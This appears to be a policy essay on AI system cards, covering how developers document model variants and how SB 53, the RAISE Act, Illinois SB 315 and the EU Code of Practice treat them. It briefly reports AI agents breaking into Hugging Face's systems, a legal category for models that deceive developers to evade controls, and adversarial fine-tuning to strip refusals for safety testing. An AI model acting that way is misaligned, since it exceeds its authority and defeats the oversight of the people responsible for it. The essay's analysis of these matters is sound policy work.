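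Customers can buy OpenAI's Pro tiers, which have few published safety results. They could not buy Anthropic's parallel-attempt setup, so its missing safety evaluation is less urgent. But a competent customer could build most of that setup, since sampling and running tests are easy and only the scoring model was private. Parallel attempts added seven points in software repair, which gives a developer reason to check what they add elsewhere.

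Anthropic's documents for model updates have grown from short to long. In August 2025 it covered Claude Opus 4.1 in an addendum to the Claude 4 card, but by 2026 it was publishing separate cards for small updates such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Google similarly argued that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than a model already tested, but Anthropic first evaluated Opus 4.8 on weapons, AI research and misalignment. Anthropic also tested the model on cyberattacks and found that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most tests.

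Mythos Preview is a bit awkward as a ceiling. Anthropic had held that model back, so being no more capable than Mythos Preview doesn't by itself make a model safe to sell to everyone. Anthropic's conclusion that the risks were low also depended on its safeguards, and the argument has to rest mainly on them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic dates its corrections. In November 2025, it replaced a chart in the Claude Opus 4.5 card because the chart showed scores from the public version of the ARC-AGI-1 test instead of the ARC Prize Foundation's scores on the semi-private version. It also admitted that it had misdescribed which of the test's public questions it had trained on. Google DeepMind says it may update a card when it improves or revises a model.

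In a footnote to its list of cards, Google DeepMind explains that Gemini 2.0 Pro is absent because it "was released as an experimental model only". This explanation has the same weakness as Google's later reasoning about previews, but it takes only one line and saves readers from wondering whether they have missed a card.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 together with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version in which several agents work on a question in parallel and compare their answers. Heavy was clearly stronger on some tests. By xAI's figures, it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 38.6% for Grok 4.

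Neither had a card at launch. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it too. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Unpublished tests may well protect the public, but outsiders could not check them. The card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after launch.

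xAI's next release went better. It dated xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) 19 September and says it evaluated the model's safety-relevant behaviour before release. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model that reasons nearly as well as Grok 4. So xAI gave its budget model a timely card, while customers who paid the most for Grok had waited six weeks for any card at all.

Grok 4 Fast can also skip reasoning to answer faster. This mode should have its own refusal results, because a model that answers without reasoning may apply a clear rule less reliably. In the API, xAI puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before each conversation and filters what users send. A refusal rate measured with the reminder doesn't show how the model behaves without it, so readers need to know whether the reminder was present when a score was measured.

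xAI and Meta have since been releasing updates quickly. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in the same July issue as GPT-5.6. By November, Hindustan Times was comparing Gemini 4 Carbon with Grok 4.7 and a newer Meta model, Muse Wonder.

The higher-compute problem also applies to Meta, which offers a mode for Muse Spark in which several agents reason in parallel, much like Grok 4 Heavy or Deep Think. The mode changes the system around the model, and Meta said in 2022 that system cards were for describing such systems.

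### Open-weight models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers let anyone download some of their models' weights. After release, the developer no longer controls how much compute people use, what scaffold they build, or whether the model still refuses anything. Anyone with the hardware and some skill can then run every variant discussed so far.

How often a model gives harmful answers depends on how people access it. Suppose a developer offers a model both on its website and as a download. The model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a filter on the website blocks 90% of those answers. A person using the website gets a harmful answer to 0.2% of harmful requests. A person who downloads the model gets one 2% of the time, because the download doesn't include the filter. Someone who then retrains the model to stop refusing may get one nearly every time. The website figure is the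 least relevant of the three to a serious attacker.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of its reasoning model R1 on its own as moderate, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o, and said that adding its risk control system raised the rating to superior. The higher rating may hold for DeepSeek's own service, but people who run the downloaded weights don't have a risk control system unless they build one.

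OpenAI used a better method when it released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks and not to refuse requests, and found that it still didn't reach OpenAI's High threshold. A card for an open model most needs to cover this kind of version. The result depends on how well OpenAI did the training, and an attacker with better data or methods a year later might produce a more capable version.

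A closed developer can describe a standard compute setting and argue about how far other settings differ from it. Users of an open model don't have to keep to a standard setting, so its system card should show how performance rises with reasoning length and number of attempts, ideally up to what a well-funded attacker could afford. Noam Brown's proposal to report capability as a function of spending fits open models best.

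Finishing tests before release also matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights. If OpenAI finds after launch that Pro is riskier than it thought, it can add a filter or withdraw the tier. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it can inform the public of later test results but can't use them to reverse the release.

Open weights let outsiders test exactly the version that the developer released, and keep testing it for years without worrying that the company has quietly changed it. If the system card has little detail, outsiders can supply much of what is missing, although somebody has to pay for the work. They can't reconstruct what the developer knew before release.

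A company known for openness may not release its best model openly. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba therefore controls that model's filters and settings as fully as OpenAI controls Astra's, and it has the same reasons to document them.

### Independent comparisons

Several groups compare what developers disclose. Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one point each, covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. IBM scored highest, with 95, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

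The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. A panel of independent experts assigns the grades using evidence on 35 indicators in six areas. No company scored higher than a C+ in the December 2025 edition.

The most recent comparison of individual cards is *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards that the website Free Systems made from 28 models' cards. It is meant to let people compare models, assess their safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting. The table shows the three side by side.

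| Developer | Latest model in the Free Systems set (2026) | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro, August | 32 | D |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3, September | 31 | D |
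| Alibaba | None | 26 | D− |
| Mistral | Le Chaton Fat, June | 18 | Not graded |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August | 14 | D |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July | Not scored | Not graded |
| Xiaomi | None | Not scored | Not graded |

The two older indices both put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of the others in the table, but they rate some of the rest differently. DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as xAI on transparency but got the same safety grade. DeepSeek has published a lot about how it trains its models, which earns points from Stanford but is little help in judging whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities.

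These scores also predate every 2026 model in the table, and OpenAI, for one, has since changed how it documents smaller models.

None of the three separately scores whether a card covers a developer's variants. Stanford assesses one flagship model per company, so OpenAI's score wouldn't change if it published nothing about Pro. The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, so a reviewer may consider a missing tier but doesn't have to. Free Systems has separate entries for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share a card, but none for a Pro tier, Deep Think or Muse Spark's multi-agent mode.

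Free Systems also shows how easily a comparison can mix up versions. Its entry for Astra leads with the 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI advertised, but the ARC Prize Foundation compares models using the lower score from its standard harness.

The *AI Agent Index*, whose 2025 edition came out in February 2026, comes closest to addressing this question. It catalogues products rather than models, so it records whether a developer has published safety results for the agent people use or only for the model inside it. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour.

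An index could score variant coverage in much the same way, by checking whether the card gives safety results, or a reason for leaving them out, for each product, tier or model that a developer sells under one name. By my count, six of the seven members of the GPT-5 family would pass, including Pro, and the router would fail.

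## What laws and public commitments require

Laws now require some of what system cards contain. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most powerful models since August 2026. None of these laws mentions Pro tiers or Deep Think. Whether a developer has to report on such a tier depends on how each law defines a model and how much a model can change before the law requires a new report.

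| Instrument | Who is bound | What triggers a report | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | No fixed trigger | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Yes, but not for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
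| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | As in California | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Rules modelled on California's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Largely | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Placing the model on the EU market | Full report to the regulator, sometimes with a public summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

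### The Seoul commitments

Leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 original signatories and four later ones. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier "models or systems" before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and be open about how they do this. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, and commercial secrets if the harm from disclosure would be disproportionate to the public benefit.

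"Models or systems" is broad enough to include a higher-compute tier, since a scaffold is part of a system. But the commitments don't require a report for each release or set a deadline for one. That is partly why UK lawmakers could accuse Google of breaking the commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro while Google insisted it was keeping them. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a safety framework, and nine of those frameworks included capability thresholds.

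### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its demanding duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow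 its safety framework. A system card that includes all this meets the reporting requirement.

The legal minimum is quite low. The seven basic items would fit on half a page, and a large developer can summarise its results without saying which checkpoint it tested, how much compute it used or how many questions it asked. The report only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful oversight, or loss of control. Reporting results on flattery or invented facts would therefore usually remain voluntary, even for the main model.

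SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so large developers set their own test for when a modification is big enough to require disclosure. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published by Public.Law, requires them to describe that test in their frameworks.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework doesn't set out a clear test for what counts as a substantial modification, or state whether Pro is one. OpenAI writes that it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. It gives more detail on when it would update a report for the EU.

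California's legislature had already defined a similar term in AB 2013, which requires developers to describe the data behind generative AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, a "substantial modification" under that law includes any new version or release, and any other material change in functionality or performance. If SB 53 used this definition, it would probably cover both GPT-5.4 Pro and every Gemini Flash update. But AB 2013 is a separate law with a different purpose, so a court wouldn't have to apply its definition to SB 53.

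Large developers must also follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about complying with it. No frontier developer may mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its half-page report apparently faces no fine under it.

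### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally rather different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law did not require a transparency report and that the amended law's requirement mirrors California's. The phrase "substantially modified" was added with that requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty as in SB 53 for large developers to explain in their frameworks how they apply the phrase.

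New York has a better way to resolve the ambiguity. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which may adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could specify, without waiting for the legislature, when a higher-compute tier needs a report. California's required annual review, which must start by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

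New York also usually gives developers less time than California to report safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Hochul's office put New York's maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only build on other developers' models. A start-up could therefore sell a scaffold that makes 32 attempts through OpenAI's API without having to produce a report, even if the scaffold outperformed Pro.

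Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It has the same penalties as New York's law. Its main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California and New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither state has an equivalent.

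The whistleblower rules and some duties to disclose information to the state begin on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. An auditor could then check whether a developer applied its own test for substantial modifications consistently. But the auditor will have little to check if the test is vague, and a yearly audit may come months after a short-lived model has been replaced.

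Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that all three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code,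 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer may take up to 15 business days longer if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The full report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and documents the tests and safeguards behind that judgement.

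The chapter also requires developers to describe the versions they sell or use, including how the versions differ in risks and safeguards. Of all these instruments, it comes closest to requiring a scope statement. The AI Office receives this description, but the public may not. Developers need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details.

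A developer must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further post-training, increased test-time compute and access to more tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on sale.

For its most capable models, a developer also has to provide an updated report every six months. OpenAI's governance framework lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The second exception could apply often. Google, for example, released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash. But this exception doesn't excuse a developer from reporting a change that undermines its safety case.

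The "similarly safe or safer" rule is a stricter version of Google's argument that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro. The reference model must normally have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, and it must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, though the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model riskier.

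Gemini 3 Flash beat 3 Pro at repairing software, so Google would have had to argue that this benchmark wasn't relevant to cyber risk or that the gain didn't matter. The Code applies the test to each risk separately, so Flash could have qualified in biology and failed in cybersecurity. The Code doesn't require an independent external evaluation or a public summary for a model that passes. This saves effort on small models, but outsiders may never see the comparison.

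One document can cover both EU and California rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws on both and has separate parts on what model reports contain and when to update them.

### Federal action in the United States

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI rules without replacing them with a national reporting law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it outrageous for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could replace its reporting rules altogether.

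Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), mainly because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This weakness is serious for model variants, because the public often can't tell that two products share weights, let alone which one a developer tested.

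US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would give the government information about a model, but a public system card would still depend on state law or the developer's choice.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might well ask about untested tiers, but the accord as reported gives customers no right to see the answer.

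### Four variants under these rules

The table gives the most likely answers under the two most developed sets of rules. New York uses California's wording, so the answers there should be much the same until the state's new office adopts rules.

| Variant | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-compute tier, same weights | Probably no separate report, but unclear | Described in the model's report, which needs an update if the tier undermines the safety case |
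| Same tier with extra training | Report if the change is "substantial" by the developer's own test | Same as above, with any new assessment finished before release |
| Smaller sibling | Report if the sibling itself passes 10^26 operations | Report if above the EU threshold, with fewer duties if "similarly safe or safer" |
| Model used only internally | Confidential summaries to the state | Usually no report until the model reaches the market |

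SB 53 measures the computing power used in training. A higher-compute tier on the same weights might make eight attempts at every question and cost eight times as much to run, but it adds nothing to that total. The law also refers to "other software" separately from the model, which suggests that a scaffold isn't part of the model. On this reading, OpenAI didn't have to publish a separate report for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

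A model and its built-in scaffold arguably count as a single AI model under SB 53, which defines one as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out how to produce outputs from its inputs. A customer who switches from the standard model to Pro would also say that the product had changed substantially. The narrower reading is probably stronger, because a frontier model must also be "trained", and nobody has trained the scaffold. No court has settled the point. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to identify every use that might count as deployment, which suggests that practitioners don't consider the boundaries obvious.

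Some legal duties still apply to the tier even without a separate report. If a developer promises in its framework to test with strong scaffolds, it has to do so. A card could also be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if it implied that its results covered Pro when the developer had good reason to think Pro was much more dangerous. The good-faith exception would probably protect a reasonable claim that the results were a proxy for Pro's, even if the claim later turned out to be wrong.

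The EU's rules handle higher-compute tiers better. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission considered a provider's further development of a model after its large pre-training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle. A Pro tier therefore doesn't count as a new model, but the Code requires the developer to describe it as a version and to consider whether the added test-time compute undermines the safety case.

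**The same tier with extra training.** Further training clearly modifies a model, so the question in California is whether the modification is substantial. The extra training can also bring a tier within the law for the first time. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Suppose a developer trains a standard model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations, then trains its higher tier with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total for the tier is

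9.0 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26

The higher-compute tier is now a frontier model, but the standard model isn't. The developer would therefore have to produce a report for its most expensive product but not for the one most people use.

Google's Deep Think upgrade of 12 February 2026 may have been the first real test of this rule, six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The upgrade reportedly ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not have a card until a week later. If 3.1 Pro was above the compute threshold and was new or substantially modified, Google should have published a report by the day of the upgrade. The model's large gains over Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the change was not minor.

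But that doesn't establish that Google broke the law. Outsiders don't know how much compute Google used to train the model, and Google reportedly held that the upgrade hadn't triggered the requirements of its safety framework. Letting a developer write its own test for whether a change is substantial is a problem because the developer can apply the test in private, and outsiders learn of the decision only if someone complains.

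SB 53 also doesn't specify which earlier model to compare with. If developers compare each update only with the previous version, small changes could add up without any one of them being "substantial". A developer's framework can prevent this by naming the last fully assessed model as the baseline.

A smaller sibling model that passes the threshold is a new frontier model and needs a report, however weak it is. Many siblings won't pass the threshold. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, though analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A sibling trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be covered by the EU's rules but not California's.

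Training compute is harder to count when a small model learns from a large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and then generated millions of answers for the small model to imitate. SB 53 doesn't specify whether any of the compute used to train the large model or generate its answers counts towards the small model's total. The EU Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer may have to count that compute under the EU Act but not under SB 53.

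A report for a sibling model may also contain very little. California requires a summary of the assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework lets the developer rely on a larger model's results, as Google did for Gemini 3 Flash, the summary can simply refer to those results. Google's Flash cards would probably meet that requirement even where they give no new dangerous-capability scores.

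SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. The requirement applies when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and employees aren't third parties. Publishing a model's output doesn't count as deployment either, so OpenAI could release 722 manuscripts by its unnamed mathematics model without having to publish a system card under the law.

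A large developer must still address internal use in its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents containing only anonymized, aggregated information.

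Under SB 53, giving a model to selected partners can count as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would cover AISI's tests. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to defend their own software, so their access probably counted as deployment. If the model was above the compute threshold, California required some kind of report, though it certainly didn't have to be 245 pages long.

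In the EU, a developer normally has to provide a model report only once the model is on the market. The AI Act's recitals treat a company's own model as being on the market if the company builds it into a product for others. They exempt models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps staff write reports would be exempt. It's less clear whether the exemption covers a model that writes most of the code for the company's public products.

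### Complaints and enforcement so far

The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had a system card. OpenAI released it in February 2026 and treated it as the company's first model at the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

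OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

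OpenAI's openness about its interpretation is easier to defend than the interpretation itself. A framework can't constrain a release very much if the developer can decide what the framework means in the system card for the disputed model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days when it materially modifies its framework. It would be useful to know whether a clarification like this one counts as a material modification.

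The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty for a missing or late card appears to have been made public since. The lack of public penalties doesn't mean companies are complying, because the law is less than a year old and Wiener himself said in February that it was too early to judge whether it was effective.

The maximum penalties also differ. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay at most $1 million for one violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a report missing for 90 days counts as one violation or many, so the total penalty in California could be much higher than $1 million.

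A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by putting its most ambitious promises in a document separate from its legal compliance framework. When the Midas Project complained, OpenAI had only its Preparedness Framework to cite. In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* similarly distinguishes the company's compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which "remains our voluntary safety policy".

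This is legitimate, and it lets a company try stricter rules without risking a fine each time it revises them. But a promise to test a higher tier now carries much more weight if it appears in the compliance document. The legal documents may also be too vague to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

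### Proposals to require more

Developers have themselves proposed some mandatory disclosure. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes requiring companies to publish a system card at deployment and update it if they substantially revise the model. This is close to what California adopted, and the word "substantially" causes the same problem in both.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to also require developers to monitor for serious incidents while they are still training or testing a model, and to strengthen their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

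The request addresses a gap in SB 53, which requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not meet any of these definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

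Neither proposal would require a developer to mention Pro, but a short rule could. In each report, the developer would list every version that it sells separately or uses extensively inside the company, and say whether the risk assessment covered that version and, if not, why. SB 53 already requires frameworks to address the decision to use a model "extensively internally", so most of this language is familiar to developers. New York's office could probably adopt the part about versions on sale as a rule. A public list of internal models would need new legislation in California, which chose to keep reports on internal models confidential.

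The strongest reason to make this mandatory is that it would treat companies equally. A developer that admits it hasn't tested a tier invites criticism, while a competitor that says nothing may avoid it. If both must fill in the same list, neither gains by staying silent, and customers can compare the answers. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues more broadly that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but calls for California to strengthen independent assessment.

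A company could satisfy the rule by listing twenty versions and writing "covered by the main model's results" beside each, but readers would learn little. Requiring one sentence of evidence for each claim would help, as would asking Illinois's auditors to check the list against the company's products. Even a bad list would have shown readers in March whether OpenAI considered GPT-5.4 Pro covered.

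Cost is a more serious objection to mandatory testing than to a required list of versions. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposed monitoring rules could create a "moat", because established companies can absorb the expense more easily than new ones. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. A list of versions would cost very little, and most start-ups wouldn't have to produce one if the requirement applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

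Mandatory disclosure can also lead companies to say less. Their lawyers may cut candid passages about uncertain results, since anything in a card could support a claim that the company misled the public. SB 53 reduces this problem by protecting reasonable statements made in good faith. That protection also gives developers a reason to record the evidence for a proxy claim before release, when it can still show that the claim was reasonable. A developer might also avoid the list by increasing a tier's compute without renaming it, so the rule would have to cover material changes in compute and safeguards as well as new products.
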